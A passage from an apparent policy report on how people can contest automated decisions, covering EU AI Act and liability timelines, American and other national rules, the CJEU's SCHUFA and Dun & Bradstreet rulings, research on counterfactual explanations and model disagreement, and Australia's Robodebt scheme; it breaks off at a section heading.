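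Article 86 nevertheless has little practical effect yet. The right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. In a presentation to national delegations, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission said that no system counts as high-risk until Section 1 applies, so Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect. The Commission was describing its proposal, but the final regulation postpones the same sections. A borrower could object that Annex III already lists credit scoring. The Commission's reading seems stronger because the annex's heading refers back to Article 6(2), but only the courts can settle the point.

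The borrower may have no right to an explanation even after 2 December 2027. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of older high-risk systems only if the system's design changes significantly after Chapter III starts to apply. Chapter III has several start dates, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) takes the relevant one for Annex III systems to be 2 December 2027, which fits the purpose of the amendment.

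The exemption also applies to a system's type and model, not just to the individual copy. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a scoring system in November 2027, the exemption also covers a bank that buys the same unchanged system in 2029. The borrower can therefore use Article 86 from 2 December 2027 if the bank's system is new to the market from that day, or later if an older system's design changes significantly. If neither happens, she may never be able to use it. Lenders often retrain their scoring models on new data, so much will depend on whether courts treat retraining as a significant change of design.

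Providers and deployers of existing high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This deadline is in the article on systems already on the market, so the better reading is that it does not cover new ones, and a benefits system launched in 2028 has to comply from the start. The law firm Cooley, however, describes it as a deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities in general.

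### Compensation for a wrong decision

The revised Product Liability Directive is the EU's newest law on compensation, but it does little for most people in this report. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it now treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Agent Liability EU's *Future Proof The Authority Stack*, a compliance guide, highlights that claimants gain access to evidence and a presumption of defect, which the manufacturer can rebut. The presumption arises only under certain conditions, such as when a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

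The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the person used the property only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data, unless the person used the data for professional purposes at all. It does not cover pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property, and a breach of privacy or discrimination is not enough by itself for a claim.

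The borrower who pays more for credit elsewhere has suffered pure economic loss, which she cannot recover under the directive. The same applies to a wrongly withheld benefit or a seller's lost income during an account suspension. A claimant who becomes clinically depressed after a false fraud accusation might qualify in principle, but she would have to show that defective software caused the illness, and her claim would be against the manufacturer, not the agency that accused her.

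The AI Liability Directive might have helped with some of the losses left out. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, where national law decides what kinds of loss count. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output, though the claimant would still have had to prove the fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone with a purely financial loss has to rely on the GDPR, if the operator infringed it, or on national contract and liability law.

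### Measures in the Americas

Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, is well designed for the borrower. It applies when AI is a substantial factor in a decision on matters such as credit, jobs or housing, even if a human signs off on the decision. The deployer must disclose beforehand that it is using the system. After an adverse decision, it must give the main reasons, including how much the AI contributed, and let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. But only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and a bank counts as compliant if its own regulators apply substantially equivalent rules on AI.

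Colorado legislators could not agree on a rewrite of the Act in August 2025 and postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Industry kept pressing to replace it. The 2024 text is still a useful model, but a Colorado borrower should check which version is in force before relying on any of these rights.

California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decision-making technology. Businesses already using the technology must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business must give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and usually let people opt out. For many decisions, the business can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the result.

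These rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The refusal would fall outside them only if the bank's employee knew how to interpret the score, examined it together with other relevant information and had the authority to depart from it. An employee who signs almost everything would find that test hard to meet. Even so, a California borrower may gain little from the rules, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers. Older federal statutes help the borrower more. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires specific reasons for a refusal whether a human or software made it, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the borrower dispute the stranger's debts.

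Brazil's general data protection law gives people a right to have solely automated decisions reviewed, expressly including those that define their credit profile. The original 2018 text required a human reviewer, but a later amendment removed that requirement, so an operator can use software to review decisions made by other software. A separate AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, would give people affected by high-risk systems the right to get an explanation, contest the decision and have a human review it. The bill would cover decisions to which AI merely contributed, so it would help the borrower more than the existing law does.

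Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal agencies, even when software only assists an official. An agency must assess a system's impact before using it, give notice, explain the decision and tell the person how to challenge it. At the two highest of four impact levels, a human must make the final decision. The directive is an instruction from the government to its own departments, and it creates no new appeal or right to damages. It does not apply to a bank's decision on a loan. Quebec's privacy law does cover private lenders, but its rules on automated decisions apply only when no human took part.

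### Who can enforce these rights

The borrower can enforce the GDPR herself by suing or by complaining to a data protection authority, which is free. The authority must deal with her complaint, and she can go to court if it does nothing or fails to report progress within three months. The authority can order the operator to correct data or stop using them.

The AI Act gives complainants a weaker position. Under Article 85, which *EU AI Act* reproduces, regulators must take complaints into account in their surveillance work and handle them under their own procedures, but the article doesn't entitle complainants to a ruling on their cases. A complaint that a high-risk system lacks the required safeguards would also be premature before December 2027, though people can already complain about practices the Act bans.

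Public enforcement can stop a harmful system without compensating the people it harmed. The amended Act gives the Commission's AI Office new powers over some systems, including those built into very large online platforms, but the fines it collects go into the EU budget. Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights gain a clearer way to obtain evidence. They can ask the market surveillance authority for documents, and the authority must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary.

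Associations can act where individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. The EU's Representative Actions Directive allows approved consumer organisations to seek a court order against a trader's unlawful practice, or redress for the consumers it harmed. The directive already covered the GDPR, and a change to the timetable extended it to the AI Act on 27 July 2026. An association still cannot enforce a duty before that duty applies. The directive covers only consumers' dealings with traders, so it does not help people in dispute with a benefits agency.

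National rules on membership can determine how many people such an action covers. In an invented example, a scoring fault costs 20,000 borrowers €150 each in more expensive credit, or €3 million in total. If people must opt in and 10 per cent do, complete success would bring 2,000 people €300,000 in total and the other 18,000 nothing. If the action covers everyone who does not opt out, the association can seek the full amount. The directive lets member states choose between opt-in and opt-out for their own residents, but people who live in another country must opt in.

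A similar restriction applies under the GDPR. A non-profit can complain or sue on a person's behalf if she authorises it, and member states may allow non-profits to act without authorisation, except to claim compensation. Britain has not given them that wider power, so an affected person there has to find a non-profit, or be found by one, before it can exercise her data protection rights on her behalf.

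### The dispute over delay

Companies had difficulty with the original date for high-risk systems because the harmonised standards were late. The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to these standards, which translate broad duties such as accuracy into tests that a provider can carry out. Cooley reports that industry and member states warned of legal uncertainty about how to demonstrate compliance. The European Parliament and Council also cited the late appointment of national authorities and the risk of much higher costs. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called the agreement a missed opportunity for deeper simplification.

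The European consumer organisation BEUC criticised the same agreement for weakening key protections. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, objected to combining the delay with the exemption for older systems. Agent Liability EU reports his warning that this creates "a loophole" that could let systems sold before December 2027 escape the Act indefinitely unless someone substantially modifies them.

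The original Act included the exemption, but the amendment moved the cut-off date sixteen months later, so any system that reaches the market in that time can also qualify. That gives providers a reason to launch before the new date and change little afterwards. Under the regulation, any significant design change triggers the full duties, and competition may force providers to update their products, but neither helps someone whose bank keeps using an old scoring model.

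The lack of technical standards is a convincing reason to delay the duties of a provider that has to test accuracy or document its training data, though it was open to challenge because the Commission itself told the member states that standards are voluntary and that providers can comply without them. It is a much weaker reason to delay the duties that matter most to the borrower. A bank needs no technical standard to tell an applicant that it used a score, or to explain what part the score played in her refusal. Lawmakers could have kept the December 2027 date for the technical requirements and applied Articles 6, 26(11) and 86 in August 2026. Some deployers might then have struggled to explain systems that their providers had not yet documented, but that difficulty justifies starting with a modest explanation, which the bank can give now without waiting for the law.

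## Giving notice, reasons and evidence

A bank that rejects an applicant has to decide when to tell her, through which channel, in what words and with what supporting material. Legal disputes are mostly about the words, but the supporting material may matter more, because an applicant can understand a refusal and still be unable to show that it is wrong.

### When, where and in what words

The GDPR requires operators to disclose automated decision-making when they obtain a person's data, and again if the person asks. Advance disclosure does little for a loan applicant, who has nothing to contest until she is refused. She needs a notice with the refusal. If a decision will stop someone's income, the notice should come before it takes effect, while a correction can still prevent the harm. An agency investigating fraud may have good reason to wait, since a warning could lead someone to hide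 evidence, but that reason no longer applies once the agency demands repayment.

The choice of channel determines whether the notice arrives. Michigan's unemployment agency put fraud questionnaires in online accounts that many claimants had stopped checking after their benefits ended. A platform makes the same mistake if it suspends a seller and explains why inside the suspended account. Operators can use two channels, record failed deliveries and try again. These steps are necessary but achieve little alone. In the earlier invented example, where the remedy reached 3 per cent of wronged people, notifying all of them instead of 80 per cent would raise that share only to 3.8 per cent. The notice's wording and enclosed evidence could help more, because they may affect whether people contest the decision, whether they get a review on the merits and whether they win.

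The GDPR also requires concise and plain language. Stewart proposes that reports to affected people be readable by a 13- or 14-year-old and available in every language spoken by more than 5 per cent of those affected. An operator could apply the same standard to any notice. But a simple sentence can still be useless. "Your existing debts are too high" is easy to read, and the woman whose credit file contains a stranger's debts might believe it. If the bank writes that it counted three loans totalling €14,200, the oldest from 2019, she will see at once that something is wrong. The list should leave out names and account numbers, since the debts may be someone else's. Specific facts would be just as useful in the statements of reasons that platforms send and in the explanations due under Article 86 of the AI Act.

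### American adverse action notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for decades, in an adverse action notice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give her the specific main reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the rules advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

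The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires more when the refusal relied on a credit report. The lender must name the credit bureau and disclose any score it used, along with the main factors that lowered the score. It must also tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request a free copy of her file and can dispute errors in it.

Stewart objects that these notices give the applicant no way to check the decision. Someone who learns that her debt-to-income ratio is too high cannot confirm the calculation, find out whether removing a disputed debt would change the result, or compare herself with similar applicants. Stewart undervalues the free credit file, where the woman in the test case could find the stranger's debts. But the file comes from the bureau and may have changed since the lender consulted it. It also omits the lender's figure for her income and the score she needed. She can therefore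 discover an error without knowing whether it was why the lender refused the loan.

### The SCHUFA case

A European borrower may first have to find out who owes her an explanation. The credit bureau calculates the score, the bank refuses the loan, and each can refer her to the other. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) resolved much of this problem in a case from Germany.

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she challenged the rejection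 in the Wiesbaden administrative court. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The judges held that "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so it easily met the requirement of solely automated processing. Whether the score had significant effects depended on how banks used it. According to the Wiesbaden court, the bank refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The score therefore played a determining role, and calculating it counted as a decision with significant effects.

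The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The borrower would have a right to an explanation but could not get one from either company. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic because it would not be the decision-maker, and the bank could not explain it because lenders generally do not have that information.

As a result, scoring of this kind is prohibited unless an exception in Article 22 applies and its safeguards are in place. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The ruling helps less against a lender that treats the score as one factor among several, because its reasoning relies on the score being close to decisive. It also came more than five years after OQ first complained to the commissioner, and did not settle whether her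 data were wrong or whether she should have been given the loan.

### A contract for €10 a month

The second case concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The bureau went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her any more because of a trade secret.

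The bureau had told CK very little. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) reports that the bureau described certain socio-demographic data about her as having been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found this explanation insufficient. The bureau supplied nothing more, but when CK tried to enforce the judgment, the city authorities in Vienna decided that the bureau had done enough, so she went to court again.

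The Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what the bureau should disclose. The list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let CK check those answers, the expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. A check was justified because the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, yet under the profiling actually used, she had been rated unable to afford €10 a month.

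The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that the bureau could not satisfy her with a general account of scoring or a flattering result that nobody had used. She was entitled to see the real profile and to be told how the bureau arrived at it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because a layperson could not follow them. The court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of her data the operator used and how. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

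Under the ruling, an operator cannot simply refuse to give an explanation because it believes that doing so would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. It must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A member state cannot decide the outcome in advance, so Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

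This is a fair way to handle a real secret, since someone independent can check whether the explanation matches the calculation. But it is slow and can leave the applicant with very little in the meantime. CK was still trying to enforce her 2019 judgment when the CJEU ruled more than five years later. Few people would go to that trouble over a phone contract, so most applicants will depend on what the operator volunteers.

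### Why an explanation rarely proves a mistake

The CJEU suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. A typical example is "You would have got the loan if you had earned €5,000 more." Such explanations are easy to understand, but Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that they seldom give applicants sufficient grounds to have a refusal reversed.

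Their argument needs a definition of a wrong decision. Suppose a bank lends when the probability of repayment is above a threshold, τ. Let x stand for the applicant's true details and p(x) for the true probability that someone with those details repays. The bank knows neither for certain. It has an estimate of the probability, p̂, from its model and a record of her details, x̃, which may contain errors. The two decisions to compare are:

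- correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ
- actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

A bank's refusal of a loan is *epistemically contestable* if the bank has misjudged what the applicant's details justify. It is *normatively contestable* if she would in fact have repaid, which is a stronger ground because the bank's own aim is to lend to people who repay. A refusal can be normatively wrong without being epistemically wrong. A bank accepts this kind of statistical error when it sets a threshold, and the error is very hard for the applicant to prove because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never received.

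Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the problem with 1,000 records from a German credit dataset. Their model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. It makes no sense for a slightly larger loan to be safer, so the model has made a mistake, but the mistake could be the approval at 1,382. The applicant can therefore show that the model is wrong somewhere near her case, but not that it should have accepted her.

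Two other popular methods have the same weakness. LIME approximates the model near the applicant with a simple weighted sum, whose weights indicate whether each factor helped or hurt. For the same applicant, it gave the size of the loan a positive weight. That suggests some of the nearby probabilities are off, though every nearby decision could still be right. Anchors finds a set of conditions that almost always produces the same decision for similar applicants. One such rule refused people with a low checking account status and a loan longer than 31.5 months. This conflicts with a sensible rule that applicants with good savings should be accepted for loans of that length. Even if the sensible rule is right, the conflict shows only that some applicants in this group received the wrong decision.

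The example is deliberately crude. The model behind the first two illustrations was right for 68 per cent of the people in the data, while approving everyone would have been right for the 70 per cent who were good risks. The example therefore cannot show how often lenders' models behave so oddly, but the logical point does not depend on how often they do.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) identify an important exception. If changing only a rejected job applicant's race would have led to an interview, that counterfactual may be enough on its own, because the employer had no right to use race, however accurately the model predicted job performance. Getting the right counterfactual is difficult, because many changes can reverse the same decision, and an employer that chooses which one to disclose can mention an extra year of experience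 and leave out race. A model may also be fair when race and gender are each considered alone, but still favour white men. Checking every combination of five such attributes would take 31 tests.

Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence that justifies a review from evidence that justifies a reversal. This distinction resolves much of the apparent disagreement. If a larger loan improves someone's chances, the bank has good reason to look at her file again, even though this does not prove that she should have the money.

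### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can do more. The woman's application for €10,000 illustrates all three, with invented figures. Her bank approves applicants whose estimated probability of repayment is above 90 per cent.

The most straightforward case is a wrong input value. The bank's model gives her 84 per cent and refuses her with the stranger's debts on file, but gives her 93 per cent and approves her without them. If she proves that the debts are not hers, the bank cannot defend the refusal without questioning the model it relies on for everyone else. If the corrected figure were 88 per cent, the bank would still have to correct its records, but the refusal would stand. She therefore needs to know both what data the model used and what result it gives with the corrected data.

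Freiesleben and colleagues call another kind overruling evidence, which is a fact that the model does not consider but that would change the decision if it did. Suppose the debts are hers and the 84 per cent is a fair estimate, but she has just signed a permanent employment contract that will double her income from next month. The model has no input for future income. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that adding evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the probabilities are correct both with and without it. In practice the bank has no model that includes the contract, so an employee has to judge how much it matters. Huq warns that human judgement can make statistical predictions worse, and this warning is more relevant here than when the debt belongs to someone else.

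The third is disagreement among equally good models, known as predictive multiplicity. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random number that starts the process. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the woman's details are correct, the bank trains 100 such models, and 42 approve her while 58 refuse. If she should get the loan, 58 models are wrong, and if she should not, 42 are wrong. A model chosen at random therefore has at least a 42 per cent chance of being wrong about her:

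probability of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

This is a useful measure of how arbitrary the result is, but it is weaker than the other two kinds of evidence. The 42 per cent describes a model drawn at random, not the probability that her refusal is wrong. If refusing her is correct, the bank happened to pick a model that got it right. A close split is a good reason for a person to reconsider the case, and perhaps for the bank to give her the benefit of the doubt, but it does not show that she would repay.

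An operator that took this seriously would send the applicant the data it used, tell her how much equally good models disagree about her, let her test corrected data, and accept facts that the model leaves out. Freiesleben and colleagues think EU citizens arguably have these rights already, since the GDPR lets people express their point of view and its preamble calls for appropriate statistical procedures. Their reading is fairly natural for the right to submit new facts, but the case for access to disagreement figures or a testing tool is more speculative, and neither CJEU ruling established such a right. Training and checking many models also costs money, but a bank could start by sending the input data, which is cheap and can support the clearest challenge. Huang and Grote likewise recommend showing people their records directly. In their example, a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio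 for a mortgage applicant, and a counterfactual explanation would expose the error only if it mentioned that ratio.

### Evidence in 168 legal cases

Stewart surveyed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025 to find out whether claimants with more access to evidence were more likely to succeed. The cases covered areas including employment, credit, housing, public benefits and online platforms. Claimants had full access if they obtained the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases, and partial access if they saw outputs or could infer patterns from aggregate data. Success included a judgment or injunction for the claimants, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Of the cases surveyed, 120 had reached an outcome.

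| Access to evidence | Resolved cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 51 | 45 | 88% |
| Partial | 58 | 56 | 97% |
| None | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Claimants with some access to evidence won 101 of 109 cases. The rate for full access is lower because six claims against platforms failed under Section 230, an American statute that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. The one success without access came in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry. Detailed explanations made no visible difference. Among claimants with access, success rates were 94 per cent with a detailed explanation, 92 per cent with a partial one and 94 per cent with none. The four claimants who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

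Stewart acknowledges that these figures do not show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, judges may order disclosure in cases that already look strong, and defendants often settle when the documents are damaging. The access measure also partly reflects how good the case already was, because borderline cases were coded as partial access if the claimant could make a specific, testable allegation. One researcher did all the coding and, when recoding 50 cases two weeks later, gave 47 the same access rating. This shows consistency but cannot reveal a mistake made both times.

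The 1 in 11 figure also calls for caution for other reasons. Another of Stewart's tables gives 13 resolved cases without access, not 11. Three of the losses were disputes between drivers and Uber or Lyft, which the case list attributes to arbitration, where better evidence might not have helped. And 17 of the 28 cases without access were still going on. The survey suggests that an explanation alone seldom wins a case, but it can't be used to estimate how many more people would succeed if an operator gave them evidence.

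The survey also sorts the cases by the main obstacle claimants faced. This was a lack of evidence in 126 of the 168 cases and not knowing the reasons for the decision in only about 7 per cent. The 7 per cent figure is probably much too low for disputes in general, because people who never learn why an operator refused them are unlikely to sue.

### Letting people test the system

Stewart proposes a right to run the system again with changed inputs whenever software played a material part in a decision against someone. That person would have 30 days to request access to a separate copy of the version of the model used in the decision, and could then try up to 50 variations. For each one, they would see the score, a margin of uncertainty and their rank among applicants, but not the model's internal workings. If the operator had not kept that version, the presumption would be in the person's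 favour.

In Stewart's invented example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old engineer called Maria a score of 0.42, below the required 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. A different name raises it to 0.58. She would have grounds for appeal if any single change turned a rejection into an acceptance, or if it produced a shift of more than 15 percentile points, or more than 5 if she was already near the threshold. Three or more changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination would also be enough. The employer would then have to justify the difference, and Maria would win if it could not.

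The results would still need interpretation. If changing the graduation year changed the decision, the employer might have a legitimate explanation, because the year reveals age but also affects how plausible a claim to 25 years' experience looks. A different decision after a change of name would be stronger evidence, because a name should have no bearing on the job. Testing is most conclusive for wrong data, because the applicant can enter the correct figure and see whether the decision changes.

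The main objections concern gaming, secrecy and privacy. Applicants might use the tests to find out what to claim. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1 per cent of the possible combinations in a typical system, and that testers have sent paired applications to American landlords since 1968 without the predicted abuse. The first reply is not fully convincing, because a cheat doesn't need to map the whole system. Someone who keeps halving a range of €50,000 can find the lowest acceptable income to the nearest €100 in nine queries. This matters mainly if the lender relies on what applicants say instead of checking payslips. Huang and Grote add that already advantaged people are better placed to exploit such knowledge. For fraud detection, where evasion is the obvious danger, Stewart would have a licensed representative run the tests.

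The other two objections also lead to limits on the number of queries. With enough answers, a competitor can reconstruct a model, or someone else can infer personal information from it. Each query withheld reduces the applicant's chance of finding the evidence she needs. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could help people choose their questions, which would make a small allowance more useful but add to the cost. Stewart proposes running a standard set of tests automatically, so that applicants would need only to request and read a report. Operators can cheat too, by making a system behave better in test mode than in real use. Stewart's safeguards against this include unannounced tests by regulators.

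The score SCHUFA introduced in 2026 suggests that credit scoring depends less on secrecy than the bureau claimed in its dispute with OQ. It uses twelve published criteria, including the age of a person's oldest credit card and any payment defaults, and the points add up to a total between 100 and 999. People can see their points and redo the sum. With a score like this, the woman in the test case could work out for herself what her total would be without the stranger's debts, with no limit on queries and no access to anyone else's data. She would still need the bank's cut-off to know whether the error had cost her the loan.

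## Opening an appeal: burden of proof, deadlines and interim protection

A person who has found the error in a decision still needs someone to reconsider it, and she can lose because of the terms of the appeal even when her evidence is good. The terms set who must prove what, how long she has to appeal, and whether she keeps her money in the meantime. They matter most in welfare, where claimants have little to live on while they wait, and Australia's Robodebt scheme got nearly all of them wrong.

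### How Robodebt raised a debt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government used software to claim back supposed overpayments of benefits, from a pilot in 2015 until June 2020. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who headed the federal administrative tribunal, describes the method it replaced. Software compared benefit records with tax records, then an officer examined the most suspicious files and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Officers handled about 20,000 such cases a year. Under Robodebt, the department sent more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal.

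The new process had five steps:

1. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the recipient had declared each fortnight.
2. If the two differed, the department wrote to the recipient and asked her to explain the difference online by a set date.
3. If she did not reply in time, or the department rejected her explanation, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights of the employment period.
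4. If the averaged income in any fortnight was high enough to reduce her benefit, the software treated her as overpaid and raised a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty.
5. If she was still on benefits and agreed no repayment plan within 28 days, the department began deducting money from her payments. It could send debt collectors after former recipients and seize their tax refunds.

Take a woman who earned A$26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. She had no work in the other 13 fortnights, claimed benefits only for those, and correctly declared that she had earned nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in all 26. Suppose, for illustration, that a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The software then calculates:

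- supposed overpayment per fortnight: (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450
- false debt: 13 × A$450 = A$5,850
- with the 10 per cent penalty: A$6,435

The tax office's total of A$26,000 is correct, so she can't disprove the debt by challenging that figure. She has to show when she earned the money, which means finding payslips or bank statements from up to five years earlier. Nobody had told her to keep them, and the employer may have closed. Students were especially exposed because, as the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford points out in Austaxpolicy, the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

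The department had warnings. Its lawyers advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, which required it to use the income a person actually received each fortnight. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later examined the pilot and concluded that if the full scheme followed the same pattern, 60 per cent of planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate (excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*).

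### Why winning an appeal changed so little

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. A Senate committee had earlier counted about 433,000 people in *Accountability and justice*. Carney estimates that only one case in 2,000 reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the independent body that could decide each case afresh. By Kyrou's counts, the tribunal's first tier questioned income averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114. Together, these amount to roughly one decision for every 1,460 debts.

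The tribunal was free and informal, but recipients had to go through two internal reviews first. The department required the original decision-maker to reconsider the case, although no statute required this, and then a separate review officer had to examine it. No one knows how many people dropped out before reaching the tribunal, because the department did not label Robodebt cases in its files.

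Some people had their debts corrected without going to the tribunal, so the tribunal figures understate how many obtained some relief. By 31 March 2017 the department had reduced 19,980 debts, 7,456 of them to zero, according to HuffPost Australia's *Centrelink sent out 20,000 false robodebts in just a few months*. But a recipient who produced payslips corrected only her own debt, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income.

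The tribunal's rulings should have had a wider effect, because many of them found fault with the method itself, which the department had used on everyone. Carney, then a tribunal member, made one such ruling in March 2017, holding that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He had asked the department for legal submissions and invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend, and its written reply did not address whether averaging was lawful. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that Carney ruled the same way four more times that year.

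The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge the March decision, but the department kept averaging, on the basis that some tribunal members accepted it, and in later cases did not mention the adverse rulings. It could do so because first-tier decisions were unpublished. An appeal to the second tier would usually have produced a public ruling, and an internal recommendation in May 2018 was not to appeal because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

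The rulings did not reach the people running internal reviews either. Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of them, told the Royal Commission that she had never read the key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Even people who won their appeals were not always kept informed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program* describes a case in which the agency had begun carrying out a tribunal decision but did not tell the person who had won it, and closed that person's complaint without contacting them.

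A public court case ended the practice. In November 2019 Deanna Amato, represented by the publicly funded Victoria Legal Aid, obtained a Federal Court order declaring her debt unlawful. A class action and large refunds followed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the class action judge criticising the government for neither following the tribunal's decisions nor appealing them.

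In October 2024, Parliament replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. It can compel the department to take part in a hearing, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. A senior panel can also issue guidance that other members must take into account. Kyrou expects these powers together to prevent a repetition, although he concedes that the department could avoid a ruling from the panel by settling the case. Carney thinks the changes are necessary but insufficient, because the tribunal can learn only from the cases that reach it. His point is persuasive for errors of fact, which may look like isolated mistakes when only a few people appeal. It is less persuasive for an unlawful rule, which one published case can be enough to expose.

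### Who has to prove the decision

Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. The department treated a mismatch between two databases as a debt unless the recipient could show otherwise. *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that Bundy said officials thought they could rely on tax data when they couldn't contact an employer, but conceded that "in hindsight" this assumption was flawed.

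Other countries would probably have rejected such a debt, though on different grounds. De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* compares how eleven jurisdictions would treat an invented case in which software accuses a taxpayer of fraud and demands more money, giving no reason except that an algorithm was used. In Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, the lack of reasons would be enough to annul the demand. In Germany, the problem would be lack of evidence. In France, both sides are expected to prove their claims, but exceptions for fraud investigations could prevent the taxpayer from seeing the source code.

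Estonia has the most useful rule for automated debts. An authority there may issue an order automatically only if software can verify the conditions for making it. Robodebt would have failed this test, because nobody can verify fortnightly earnings from an annual total. A duty to give reasons protects people less, because an agency can satisfy it by accurately describing a bad method.

Who bears the burden of proof also has financial consequences. In an invented example, an agency finds 1,000 discrepancies, of which 400 reflect a real debt of A$2,000 each and 600 would lead to a false debt of the same size. If recipients must disprove the debts and half of the 600 cannot, the agency takes A$600,000 from people who owe nothing. If the agency must prove each debt, it might spend A$150 a case getting records from employers, or A$150,000 in total, and lose another A$160,000 because it finds no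 records for a fifth of the real debts. The total of A$310,000 is about half of what the agency would wrongly take under the other rule.

The result changes with better data. If only 100 of the 1,000 debts were false, putting the burden of proof on recipients would lead to A$100,000 in wrongful recovery, while putting it on the agency would cost A$510,000 in checks and lost debts. An agency with very reliable data therefore has a case for asking recipients to respond first. It still shouldn't treat silence as proof, because a recipient may never have received the letter. A fair compromise is to require recipients to say what is wrong and hand over any records they have, while the agency uses its own powers to get the rest. Robodebt's designers gave up those inquiries to save staff time, although the department had the power to question employers and recipients did not.

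### Deadlines for both sides

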